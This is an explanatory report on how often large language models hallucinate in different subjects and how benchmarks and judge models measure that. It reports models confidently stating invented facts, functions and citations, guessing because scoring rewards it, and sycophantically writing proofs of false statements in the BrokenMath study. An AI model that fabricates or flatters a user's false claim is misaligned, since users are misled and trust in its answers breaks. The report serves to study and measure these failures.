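# Hallucination in large language models by subject, from practical programming to advanced mathematics

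## What counts as a hallucination and how a model comes to produce one

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and people use them to write software, look up court cases, summarise medical guidelines and attempt mathematical proofs. Occasionally the text contains a statement that is false, or that no source supports, in the same confident tone as the rest. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. The reported rate of hallucination varies with the subject, the model and, to a surprising degree, what researchers count as one.

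### How a model learns to write

In pretraining, the first of two main training stages, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it assigns a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually follows each passage. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it, p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁). To write a reply, the model picks a next token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats.

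Nothing in this procedure separates true sentences from false ones because, as OpenAI explains in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the training text has no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language. A model learns the regular patterns in those examples. Spelling follows rules that recur in millions of documents, so spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. A private person's date of birth follows no rule, and a model that never learned the date can still complete the words "was born on" with a date in the correct format.

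In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Each of those answers is a plausible date. A model produces recalled and guessed dates through the same arithmetic and in the same form, so nobody can tell them apart from the wording. The disagreement among the three dates is some evidence of guessing, and Kalai and colleagues point to earlier work that found signals of a reply's accuracy in a model's internal activations. A person who sees only one reply has neither kind of evidence.

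The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example dialogues and on ratings of its replies. It learns to answer questions, follow instructions and, ideally, admit ignorance. This reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, attribute much of the problem to the tests developers use to choose between versions of a model. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small p is. If a test also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, a guess would earn p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average, and guessing would be better only when p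 is above one half.

A reply of the "I don't know" kind, or one that declines to answer, is an abstention. OpenAI gives figures for two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, that show how much abstentions matter:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that lists only accuracy ranks o4-mini first, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. But this incentive to guess is about the same in every subject, so it cannot by itself explain why errors cluster in some subjects.

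In closed-book answering, a model uses only what it learned in training, without searching or consulting documents. Many products now search the web or read files the user supplies, which makes a different failure possible, where the model has the right document but misreports it. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. These steps often help with hard problems, but each one can also introduce a false statement.

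### Truth and support

Some hallucinations misstate a fact about something real, such as a person's birthday. In others, called fabrications, the model invents the thing itself, such as a software package, a theorem, a court case or a paper. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without access to outside sources. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave the title of a supposed 2005 Harvard thesis on algebraic methods, and Meta's Llama gave that of a supposed 2007 MIT thesis on algorithms for playing games. The real dissertation dates from 2001 and has none of these titles.

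Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on whether it is judged against the facts of the world or against a source, such as a document the user has supplied. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which these two tests produce different results. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London and is asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the only document supplied, so a researcher who studies summaries might mark it as a hallucination, while one who studies factual question answering would not. The passage supports the answer "221B Baker Street", but that answer is false because no such detective ever lived there.

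The older test for hallucination is whether the source supports the output. Liu and colleagues trace the term to work on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and then to summarisation, where it covered any detail missing from the article, even a true one. As models improved, people also began to use the word for factual errors.

When the user supplies no document to check an answer against, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, propose using the model's training data. By this standard, a model that repeats a common misconception from its training text has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. The distinction is useful to developers because the two problems need different remedies. Teaching a model to abstain, for example, does not give it new knowledge. But outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, which makes the distinction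 hard for them to apply. Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

Researchers differ on whether a claim that nobody can check counts as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown, and count only the false ones. In one of their examples, a model is given a document stating that Freedonia, the fictional country in the Marx Brothers film *Duck Soup*, has no real capital, but it replies that the capital is Freedstadt and the population is two million. They mark the capital false and the population unknown. Bang and colleagues, in their test of long answers, counted unverifiable claims as hallucinations. This choice alone can change the measured hallucination rate, presumably most in subjects about which little has been published. The rest of this report uses the broader definition, in which a hallucination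 is a statement presented as fact that is false or that no source or supplied document supports.

A reply that cites sources can fail the support test in two ways. In a reference failure, the cited source does not exist or its details are wrong. In a content failure, the source exists but does not contain what the model attributes to it, so checking only that it exists will not catch the error. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of conversations about law, research, medicine and coding, includes an example of a content failure. A model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but described its questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", when they were meant to have answers that do not change over time.

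### Whether a wrong step counts

Authors also disagree on whether a reasoning error, which is a wrong step in a calculation or an argument, counts as a hallucination. This disagreement matters more than the others for comparing subjects.

Fan and colleagues don't count such errors as hallucinations. They define hallucination purely as a lack of grounding, either in supplied documents or in what the model has learned, and they give "1+1=3" as an example of faulty reasoning, which they classify separately. They argue that recall and reasoning are different abilities and should be tested separately. The remedies also differ, since a web search can supply a missing date but does little to fix a deduction that goes wrong halfway.

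In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) use the word more widely. They altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible but false statements, then asked models to prove them. When a model misses the flaw and writes an argument anyway, they say it "hallucinates a proof for the false statement". They also treat this as sycophancy, the tendency to accept whatever the user asserts. Their usage is defensible because a convincing proof of a false theorem presents a false statement as fact, which fails the truth test, and an expert has to find the flaw by hand. Inability is not always the cause, since even a small model usually disproved the same statements when asked to.

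Other authors are harder to place. Kalai and colleagues asked models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The answer is one, but DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7. They classify these errors as hallucinations because they contradict the user's prompt, though a miscount seems similar to "1+1=3". Liu and colleagues seem to take the narrow view when they write that "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination", but the errors they exclude are mostly bad planning. In a chess example, they count as a hallucination the claim that White can capture the black queen in one move when a pawn stands in the way. By that standard, a false sum would seem to count too.

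Whether reasoning errors count as hallucinations can reverse a ranking of subjects. In *HalluGuard*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) count both data-driven hallucinations (wrong or missing knowledge) and reasoning-driven ones (logical missteps), but label them separately. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, they classed 1,946 of 1,985 wrong outputs as reasoning errors. They report 19 factual flaws, which leaves 20 outputs unaccounted for, but the share they print, 1.9 percent, fits 39 better. Either way, factual flaws make up about one or two percent of the total. On a benchmark of general instruction-following, the factual share was 11.1 percent of 3,499 errors.

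Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gets 30 of 100 mathematics problems and 20 of 100 history questions wrong, and that every history error is factual. If all errors count as hallucinations, the rate is 30 percent in mathematics and 20 percent in history. If reasoning errors do not count and the MATH-500 proportions hold, the same answers give a mathematics rate of about half a percent, and mathematics looks like one of the safest subjects. Those proportions may well not hold in research mathematics, where proofs rely on named theorems and earlier papers that a model can misstate or invent. Exercises with a short final answer give a model fewer chances to make such errors.

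Factual errors and reasoning errors are also harder to separate than the counts suggest. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that what it calls context-sensitive factual hallucinations are very common in reasoning models. These are false statements of fact that appear partway through a chain of reasoning even though the model has the relevant knowledge. For example, a model might correctly factor 91 as 7 × 13 when asked directly, then treat 91 as prime on the fortieth line of a derivation. One grader could reasonably call that a factual error, and another could reasonably call it a reasoning error.

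The sections below cover both kinds, because a person who relies on an answer has to catch both. In those sections, "reasoning error" means a wrong step, and each figure for mathematics has a note on whether it includes such steps. An invented theorem is a fabrication under either definition, even when it appears in the middle of an argument.

### An invented function and an invented lemma

Fabrication looks quite different in a program and in a proof. In a program, it can be a call to a function that doesn't exist. Fan and colleagues give the example of `pandas.read_jsonl("data.jsonl")`. The Python library pandas, which is used for tables of data, has no `read_jsonl` function, so Python stops and reports an error when the program reaches that line. The name is what one would expect, because pandas does have a function called `read_json` and JSONL is a real file format.

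A model's proof might contain the sentence "By a standard lemma, every continuous function on an open interval is bounded." (A lemma is a minor theorem used to prove a larger one.) There is no such lemma. The real theorem requires the interval to be closed and bounded, and the function 1/x is continuous between 0 and 1 but grows without limit as x approaches 0. The invented lemma resembles the real theorem about as closely as `read_jsonl` resembles `read_json`, but nothing halts a written proof at the false line. Each later step may follow correctly from the one before, and the final result may even be true. To catch the error, a reader has to remember the exact conditions of the real theorem or think of a counterexample. Software can catch it only if someone writes the argument as a formal proof, in a language such as Lean that lets software check every step. The missing lemma then causes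 an error much as the missing function does.

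## How to measure a hallucination rate in one subject

One invented function or lemma is poor evidence of how often a model invents things. Measuring a rate requires choosing questions, deciding what counts as an error and finding a way to grade hundreds or thousands of replies. Two benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) do this differently. AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses factual questions with short answers. HalluHard, the source of the `read_jsonl` example above, uses conversations with long answers that cite sources.

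### Choosing the questions

A good test has questions like those people actually ask in the subject, but it also needs answers that a grader can clearly mark right or wrong. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives priority to clear grading. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Each has a short, exact answer, such as a date, a name or a number.

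GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or discarded the unsuitable ones. The question "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 revised it to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that concerns a web page rather than Python. This method makes it easy to add new subjects, although people still review the results. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's phrasing may favour related models. All the questions are in English and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the law score may be a poor guide to how a model handles Brazilian law.

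They also tried each question on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. This helps the test distinguish between models, but the resulting rates are for hard questions. A programmer who mostly asks about common functions should expect fewer errors than the software engineering score suggests. The filter also complicates comparisons between subjects, because it may remove more of the ordinary questions from one subject than from another.

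For HalluHard, Fan and colleagues compiled 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medical guidelines and 200 on coding, and had experts review them. They based half the research questions on papers with 5 to 30 citations and half on papers with more than 1,000, so the research rate is an average over obscure and famous work, and a different mix would presumably change it. They left out papers published after 2023 so that the material could have been in the models' training data. Another model then asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, which is closer to real use than a single question. The follow-ups also affected the results, because hallucination rates rose as conversations about law, research and medicine went on and fell in those about coding.

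The number of questions limits how small a difference a test can detect. If a model gets 20 percent of 1,000 questions wrong, the 95 percent margin of error is about 2.5 points either way. With 100 questions it is about 8 points. Jackson and colleagues published only 600 of their questions, a tenth of the total, to keep the rest out of training data, and they warn that 600 are too few for results by domain.

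Asking each question several times averages out the variation in a model's replies, but it can't make up for questions that represent the subject badly. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares companies that host the same openly available models. Raising the number of runs per question from 10 to 25 narrowed the average margin of error on its long-document test from 4.7 points to 2.6. In the same comparison, 24 of 103 hosted versions scored measurably below Artificial Analysis' own copy of the model, so a tester should also record which company hosted the model.

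### Answers, claims or whole replies

When questions are short, each reply contains one answer, so the unit to count is obvious. A long reply may contain a dozen statements, and the tester can measure either the share of statements that are hallucinated (the claim-level rate) or the share of replies with at least one hallucination (the response-level rate).

The response-level rate can be much higher than the claim-level rate. If a fraction r of claims is hallucinated, a reply has n claims and the errors are independent, the response-level rate is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Replies in one HalluHard sample had about 12 claims each, and at that length a claim-level rate of 5 percent becomes a response-level rate of 46 percent. Real errors cluster, which would lower the response-level rate. In HalluHard's research conversations, for instance, between 4 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's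 first replies appeared again later.

A claim-level rate suits a reader who checks statements one at a time, and it allows a fairer comparison between models that write at different lengths. A response-level rate suits someone who uses the whole reply at once, such as a programmer running a script that one bad function call will stop.

Fan and colleagues graded individual claims in law, research and medicine. They sampled up to five per reply, so that a model could not improve its score by writing less. For code they graded the whole reply, because a program may define a function in one place and call it in another. A judge that searched the web for the call alone would find nothing and wrongly mark it as invented. This choice is sensible, but it means that HalluHard's published overall average mixes a per-reply rate for code with per-claim rates for the other subjects.

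Neither benchmark grades proofs. AA-Omniscience requires an answer without an explanation, so a reasoning error on a mathematics question affects the score only if it leads to a wrong final answer. HalluHard excludes reasoning errors by definition.

### Fixing the ground truth

For AA-Omniscience, the ground truth (what the grader treats as correct) is an answer key taken from the source publications. This makes grading quick and repeatable, but some answers in such keys are wrong. Fan and colleagues cite an estimated error rate of about 3 percent for SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from the previous section. That hardly matters for a model that gets half the questions wrong, but if a model gets only 5 percent wrong, mistakes in the key could account for more than half of its apparent errors.

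Open-ended questions have no answer key, so Fan and colleagues told models to cite a source for each factual claim and used that source as the ground truth. A claim fails if it has a reference failure or a content failure. The main advantage of this method is that it works for almost any claim, including those no test designer anticipated.

The drawback is that the rate no longer measures falsehood alone. A true statement attached to the wrong paper counts as a hallucination, while a false statement with no citation is not counted, because the software extracts only claims that come with a reference. Under the instructions for legal questions, a citation fails if a single detail, such as the year, is wrong or if the source supports the description only in part. A lawyer who has to file the citation would probably want rules this strict, but someone who only wants to know whether the legal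 rule is right would find the rate too high.

### Whether the model may abstain

A test that measures hallucination should allow abstention, because a model that doesn't know the answer can otherwise only guess. Requiring an answer may be acceptable when testing how much a model knows, since a cautious model might otherwise withhold correct answers. AA-Omniscience gives models no documents or tools and tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Users seldom add such an instruction, so they may see more guessing than the test records.

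Jackson and colleagues sort replies into four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the key is 24.8 million Btu (a unit of heat) per short ton. The reply "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partial, incorrect and abstained replies, the three main measures are:

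- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- conditional hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Artificial Analysis calls the second measure the hallucination rate. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, not among all questions. The index runs from −100 to 100 and subtracts a point for every wrong answer.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the scores of two leading models from September 2026, which show how much the choice of measure matters. GPT-6 Astra had an accuracy of 63 percent and a conditional rate of 51 percent. It failed to answer 37 of every 100 questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 51 percent of those, or about 19. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an accuracy of 50 percent and a conditional rate of 15 percent, which makes 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions.

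| Per 100 questions | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 63 | 50 |
| Wrong | about 19 | 7.5 |
| Partial or abstained | about 18 | 42.5 |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 51% | 15% |
| Wrong as a share of correct and wrong answers | 23% | 13% |
| Published index | 43 | 42 |

Astra's conditional rate is more than three times Argon's. Astra gave about two and a half times as many wrong answers overall (19 per hundred questions, compared with 7.5), and its full answers were wrong a little under twice as often. A user who reads every reply will mostly care about the overall rate. The conditional rate is more useful for judging how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer.

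The index scores nearly tie because Astra's extra correct answers offset its extra errors, but this depends on the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might subtract half a point, which would put Astra ahead by about 54 to 46. Subtracting two points would put Argon ahead by 35 to about 25. A hospital might reasonably prefer the heavier penalty, while someone looking for leads to check might prefer the lighter one.

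A model that knows very little can also have a low conditional rate. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, at 1 percent. A model that answered two of 100 questions correctly and abstained on the rest would have a rate of zero. Its index would be 2, which is low now but higher than the scores of most of the 36 models in the original paper, where only three scored above zero. It is safest to report accuracy, wrong answers per 100 questions and abstentions together.

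### Comparing figures from different versions

In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave conditional rates of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model. The test had changed since September, when GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51 percent, so the higher figure for GPT-6.2 Astra may not mean that the newer model is worse.

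For version 1.1, released in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions it had made public and those that had become so easy that they no longer separated models. It also added new questions and revised ambiguous or erroneous ones. The new set has 3,000 questions, half the earlier number (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). The index, now called the Net Score, fell by a mean of 2 points and a median of 0.6. Artificial Analysis attributes the lower scores to the removal of the easy questions, not to any decline in the models.

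The index can change little on average even when one model's conditional rate changes a lot. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 15 percent in September and is 4 percent in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Removing easy questions that Argon had answered correctly cannot explain the drop, because the formula does not include correct answers. The drop must come from the other changes to the questions, or from a change in the model or in how Artificial Analysis ran it.

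The figures from September and November therefore do not establish that GPT-6.2 Astra hallucinates more than GPT-6 Astra. That would require comparing the two on the same version. Converting the 59 percent into a number of wrong answers also requires knowing the accuracy. At 65 percent accuracy, it would mean about 21 wrong answers per 100 questions, and at 70 percent, about 18.

### Choosing a judge model

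Most testers use a language model, called a judge model, to grade the replies of other models. Thousands of replies from dozens of models are too many for people to grade, and simple text matching would reject correct answers worded differently from the reference answer.

With an answer key, the judge only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing, but its instructions can still affect subjects differently. In AA-Omniscience, a number normally has to match the key to its last significant figure, but a version number or legal section number has to match exactly. One example in the instructions asks which version of NumPy, a Python library, introduced a certain feature. The key is "1.5.0", and the judge must mark "1.5" as incorrect, although "25" earns a partial grade when the key is 24.8. Rules like this could raise the measured rate in software and law, depending on how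 many questions ask for such numbers.

Jackson and colleagues tried four judge models and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed best with human grading, but they don't report how closely it agreed. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini judge with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also citing agreement with people. Most models' scores on the company's overall Intelligence Index changed by less than a point. But that index combines many tests, and the company changed the judge on only some of them, so the effect on a hallucination rate could have been larger.

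Long answers need a more elaborate judge. In HalluHard, one model extracts individual claims and the sources cited for them. For each claim, a second component writes a search query, receives five results and checks whether they are sufficient. If not, it tries again, up to five times. At each attempt it can also open some results in full, typically two web pages and one PDF. The software then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and GPT-5-mini judges the reference and the content separately. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination. When the judge cannot decide, the claim goes to a model that can search the web freely.

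Reading the full text is the main improvement over SAFE, an earlier, widely used judge that reads only the short extracts a search engine returns. These extracts seldom include details from tables or footnotes, so SAFE can reject a true claim for lack of evidence. It can also accept a false claim because an extract is ambiguous. A full-text judge can still be blocked by a site. When that happens, the judge is instructed not to mark the claim as a hallucination, and the published rate covers only claims it could check. In a subject with many paywalled sources, those claims may not be typical of the rest.

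### Checking the judge against people

The final step is to have people grade a sample of the same replies. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students extract and grade the claims in ten replies to research questions. The work took around ten hours for slightly more than 120 claims, or about five minutes per claim, because the students had to understand the papers first. At that pace, the 1,500 claims that HalluHard can include for one model in one subject would take about 125 hours.

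| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Checking that a paper exists is fairly easy, and all three automatic judges do it well. Deciding whether a paper supports a statement is harder. HalluHard's judge is the best of the three at this, but it still disagrees with the students on about one claim in eight. The students disagreed with each other on about one in thirteen, so part of the difficulty comes from the claims themselves.

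This check used only 120 claims, so the margin of error on 87.9 percent is about 6 points either way, and probably more because the claims come from only ten replies. It also covers only research questions, and a judge may do better or worse on court opinions or medical guidelines. Anyone measuring the rate in one subject should repeat the check in that subject.

Overall agreement can also make a judge look more accurate than it is when most claims have the same verdict. On HalluHard's research questions, 84 percent of the claims that Claude Opus 4.5 made without web search failed the content test. If that figure is right, a judge that failed every claim would agree with perfect graders 84 percent of the time. A tester therefore needs to measure both the share of hallucinated claims that the judge catches and the share of sound claims that it passes.

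### How judge errors shrink differences

Suppose a judge is right 90 percent of the time on both hallucinated and sound claims, and that 5 of every 100 claims are hallucinated. The judge catches 4.5 of those 5, but it also flags 9.5 of the 95 sound claims. The measured rate is 14 percent, nearly three times the true one. At a true rate of 50 percent, the judge misses 5 hallucinations and wrongly flags 5 sound claims, so the measured rate is correct.

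| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% |

In general, if the judge catches a fraction s of hallucinated claims and passes a fraction q of sound ones, a true rate t produces a measured rate of (1 − q) + (s + q − 1) × t. The factor s + q − 1 is 0.8 in this example, so the measured difference between any two subjects is a fifth smaller than the true difference. Ratios shrink more. If the true rates in two subjects are 50 percent and 5 percent, the first is ten times the second, but the measured rate is only about three and a half times as high.

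Solving the same formula for t corrects the measured rate. On research questions with web search, HalluHard's judge found content failures in 29.5 percent of claims by Claude Opus 4.5 and 51.6 percent of claims by GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode. If we assume the judge is right 87.9 percent of the time on both kinds of claim, the true rates would be about 23 and 52 percent, a gap of 29 points instead of 22.

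Judge errors can create differences between subjects as well as shrink them. Suppose the true rate is 20 percent in both law and research, but the judge is right 95 percent of the time on legal claims and 85 percent on research claims. The measured rates would be 23 and 29 percent, and research would look worse only because the judge makes more errors on research claims.

Low rates need the most care. In the example with a true rate of 5 percent, the judge flags 14 of every 100 claims, and 9.5 of those 14 are false alarms. A random sample of 120 claims would contain only about six real hallucinations, too few to estimate what share the judge catches. It is more efficient to have people recheck a set number of flagged claims and a set number of passed ones in each subject. If about 32 percent of the flagged claims and 0.6 percent of the passed claims turn out to be hallucinated, the corrected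 rate is 0.14 × 32 + 0.86 × 0.6, or 5 percent.

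## What comparisons between subjects show

Comparing how often a model hallucinates in medicine and in law requires testing both subjects with the same method. Few studies do this, and their results depend heavily on which questions they use and what they count. HalluHard, the benchmark of long conversations, shows some of the widest gaps between subjects. Fan and colleagues tested 15 models and settings closed-book, and the table shows eight of them. The law, research and medicine columns give the percentage of claims that were hallucinated, while the coding column gives the percentage of replies with at least one hallucination.

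| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning on | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
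| DeepSeek Reasoner | 55.7 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 74.6 |

### Law, research and medicine

In all 15 cases, the hallucination rate in law was at least 18 points lower than in research or medicine. This is the soundest comparison in the table because all three subjects use the same unit and judging method. Neither research nor medicine was consistently worse. Medicine had the higher rate in eight of the 15 cases, and the two rates were within four points of each other in all but one of the 15.

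Differences between the questions could explain much of the gap. Some of the legal questions come from bar examinations, which test settled rules. In one, a mechanic on trial for assault calls a witness to testify that the mechanic said, the night before the crime, that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The model has to decide whether the court may hear this, which depends on the hearsay rule and its exception for statements of intention. Any textbook on American evidence law covers both. But half of the research questions come from papers with at most 30 citations. A legal test built on little-known rulings from local courts might well have produced hallucination rates like those on the research questions.

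The choice of questions can matter more than the subject. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of about 1 percent for the GPT-5 family, even without web search, on LongFact, an older benchmark of long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, models from that family averaged between 65 and 85 percent. The difference is partly due to HalluHard also counting a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, but it is still larger than any gap between subjects in the table. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found no sign that hallucination depended on the subject.

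The gaps between subjects also change with the strength of the model. Claude Opus 4.5 is the largest model in its family and Haiku 4.5 the smallest. Opus's hallucination rate was 37 points lower than Haiku's in coding and 22 points lower in law, but only 9 points lower in research. The gap between coding and research was 30 points for Haiku and 58 for Opus. All the models in the table date from the second half of 2025. Newer models probably have lower rates, since GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5 in every subject, but the gaps between subjects may have changed.

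Small differences in the table mean little, because changing a model's settings can shift its rate by several points. GPT-5.2 with reasoning on had nearly equal rates in law and coding, 33.5 and 32.2 percent. But its rate in law was 28.8 percent when Fan and colleagues set it to reason less than the default, and 25.7 percent when they set it to reason more. When they varied temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, another model's rate in law moved by almost 5 points. Web search removed most of the difference between subjects for Opus, whose four rates were all between 29 and 33 percent, but GPT-5.2's rates still ranged from 16 to 53 percent.

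### Why the coding column is different

Coding had the lowest rate in 13 of the 15 cases, but its figures are not directly comparable with the others because a coding reply fails if it contains even one invented item. If a reply by Opus contains ten items in total, counting installation commands, imports and function calls, and errors are independent, the formula in the previous section converts a response-level rate of 25.7 percent to about 3 percent of items. With only three items per reply, it would be about 9 percent.

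The difference in units may also explain why the two DeepSeek models seem to do worse in coding than in law. If each coding reply contains ten items, DeepSeek Reasoner's 74.6 percent becomes about 13 percent per item, far below its 55.7 percent of claims in law. A common unit would therefore make coding look better than it does in the table, and much better for some models.

What counts as an error pulls the other way. The judge looks for three faults in code:

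- a command that installs a package or version that does not exist
- an import of a package that does not exist, or of something a real package does not contain
- a call to a function that does not exist, or an invented argument to a real function

The call `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)` contains an invented argument, `ignore_comments`. Python's `json.loads` function is real, but it has no option to ignore comments. A program that sorts a list in the wrong order or deletes the wrong file still passes a check for invented names if every name in it is real.

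In law, research and medicine, a claim also fails if its source exists but does not support it. The closest equivalent in code would be a reply that misdescribes a real function, but this is not among the three faults. The omission probably matters a great deal, because content failures were far more common than reference failures wherever the judge checked for both. In research, for example, 84 percent of Opus's claims had a content failure and 39 percent had a reference failure.

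Comparing the coding rate with the 39 percent is therefore fairer. Opus gave a non-existent or wrongly described source for about two in five research claims, but invented perhaps one item in ten or thirty when it wrote code. The gap is still large, but it does not measure how often the code does what the user wanted.

The coding questions also don't represent everyday programming. Fan and colleagues modelled them on an earlier study of invented packages, and many seem likely to draw out package names. One asks for five libraries in the programming language Scala that implement a gossip protocol (a way for servers to share updates). A request to fix a loop gives a model much less opportunity to invent a package. Rates also vary with the programming language. GPT-5 with reasoning off had a rate of 29 percent in Python and 62 percent in the less widely used Elixir. That 33-point gap within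 one subject is nearly as large as the model's gap between law and research.

### Nine domains and three types of error

A common unit is harder to find when the tasks vary more. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, wrote 10,923 prompts in nine domains, including programming, summarisation and attributing scientific claims to sources. For each domain they built software that splits a reply into small units and checks each one against a reliable source. They applied it to about 150,000 replies from 14 models. Even the best models hallucinated as many as 86 percent of the facts in their replies, depending on the domain.

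That 86 percent is a maximum, so it does not describe a typical reply or subject, and it comes from models that are now at least about two years old. Each domain also has its own checking software, so the rates in programming and summarisation are shares of different things, much as in HalluHard. Still, the range is wide enough that an average over all nine domains would be a poor guide to any one of them.

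Fan and colleagues also mention that in HALoGEN, larger models generally hallucinated less than smaller ones when a task called for an answer, but not necessarily when the right response was to refuse. This affects such averages because a subject with many unanswerable questions could benefit less from a larger model.

HALoGEN's three types of error have remained more useful than the hallucination rates it reported. Type A is an incorrect recollection of something in the training data, type B repeats an error that was in the training data, and type C is a fabrication. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, the error is type A if the training data had the right year and type B if it had the wrong one. If the model invents the treaty, the error is type C.

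Two subjects with the same hallucination rate could have quite different mixtures of these types. Correcting the training documents would help with type B errors, but errors in recalling a correct document require a different remedy, such as a search when the question is asked. Bang and colleagues would call type B errors factual errors, not hallucinations. Assigning an error to a type requires some knowledge of the training data, so Ravichander and colleagues classify errors only by their likely origin.

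### Ordinary conversations

Benchmark questions are usually harder than the ones people ask every day. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) used real conversations instead. The researchers took English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations from April to August 2023. Software grouped these by the similarity of their opening questions, and GPT-4o named each group from its most distinctive words. The researchers picked 400 conversations, taking more from the larger groups, and graded all 800 replies by hand.

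They found hallucinations in 251 replies, or 31.4 percent. The table gives the rates for nine of the 24 topics.

| Topic | Replies with a hallucination |
|---|---|
| Mathematics and number problems | 60% |
| Dates, time and calendar information | 60% |
| AI models and machine learning | 42% |
| Medical and health information | 36% |
| Science, physics and environment | 33% |
| Geography and world affairs | 32% |
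| Finance and investment | 28% |
| Professional emails and business writing | 17% |
| Philosophy, definitions and legal concepts | 0% |

The mathematics is elementary. The group's distinctive words include "prime", "square", "root", "2x" and "probability". In one conversation, the user asked for the price of a bat, given that a bat and a ball cost $1.20 together and the ball costs 20 cents more than the bat. The chatbot set up the correct equation but made an algebra mistake. Ren and colleagues count this as a hallucination, so their 60 percent includes reasoning errors, and probably consists mostly of them.

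The figure is also dated, since it comes from conversations with 25 chatbots from 2023. Almost 46 percent of the conversations were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and only about five of the 400 were with GPT-4, then among the strongest available. Today's leading models rarely fail at school algebra.

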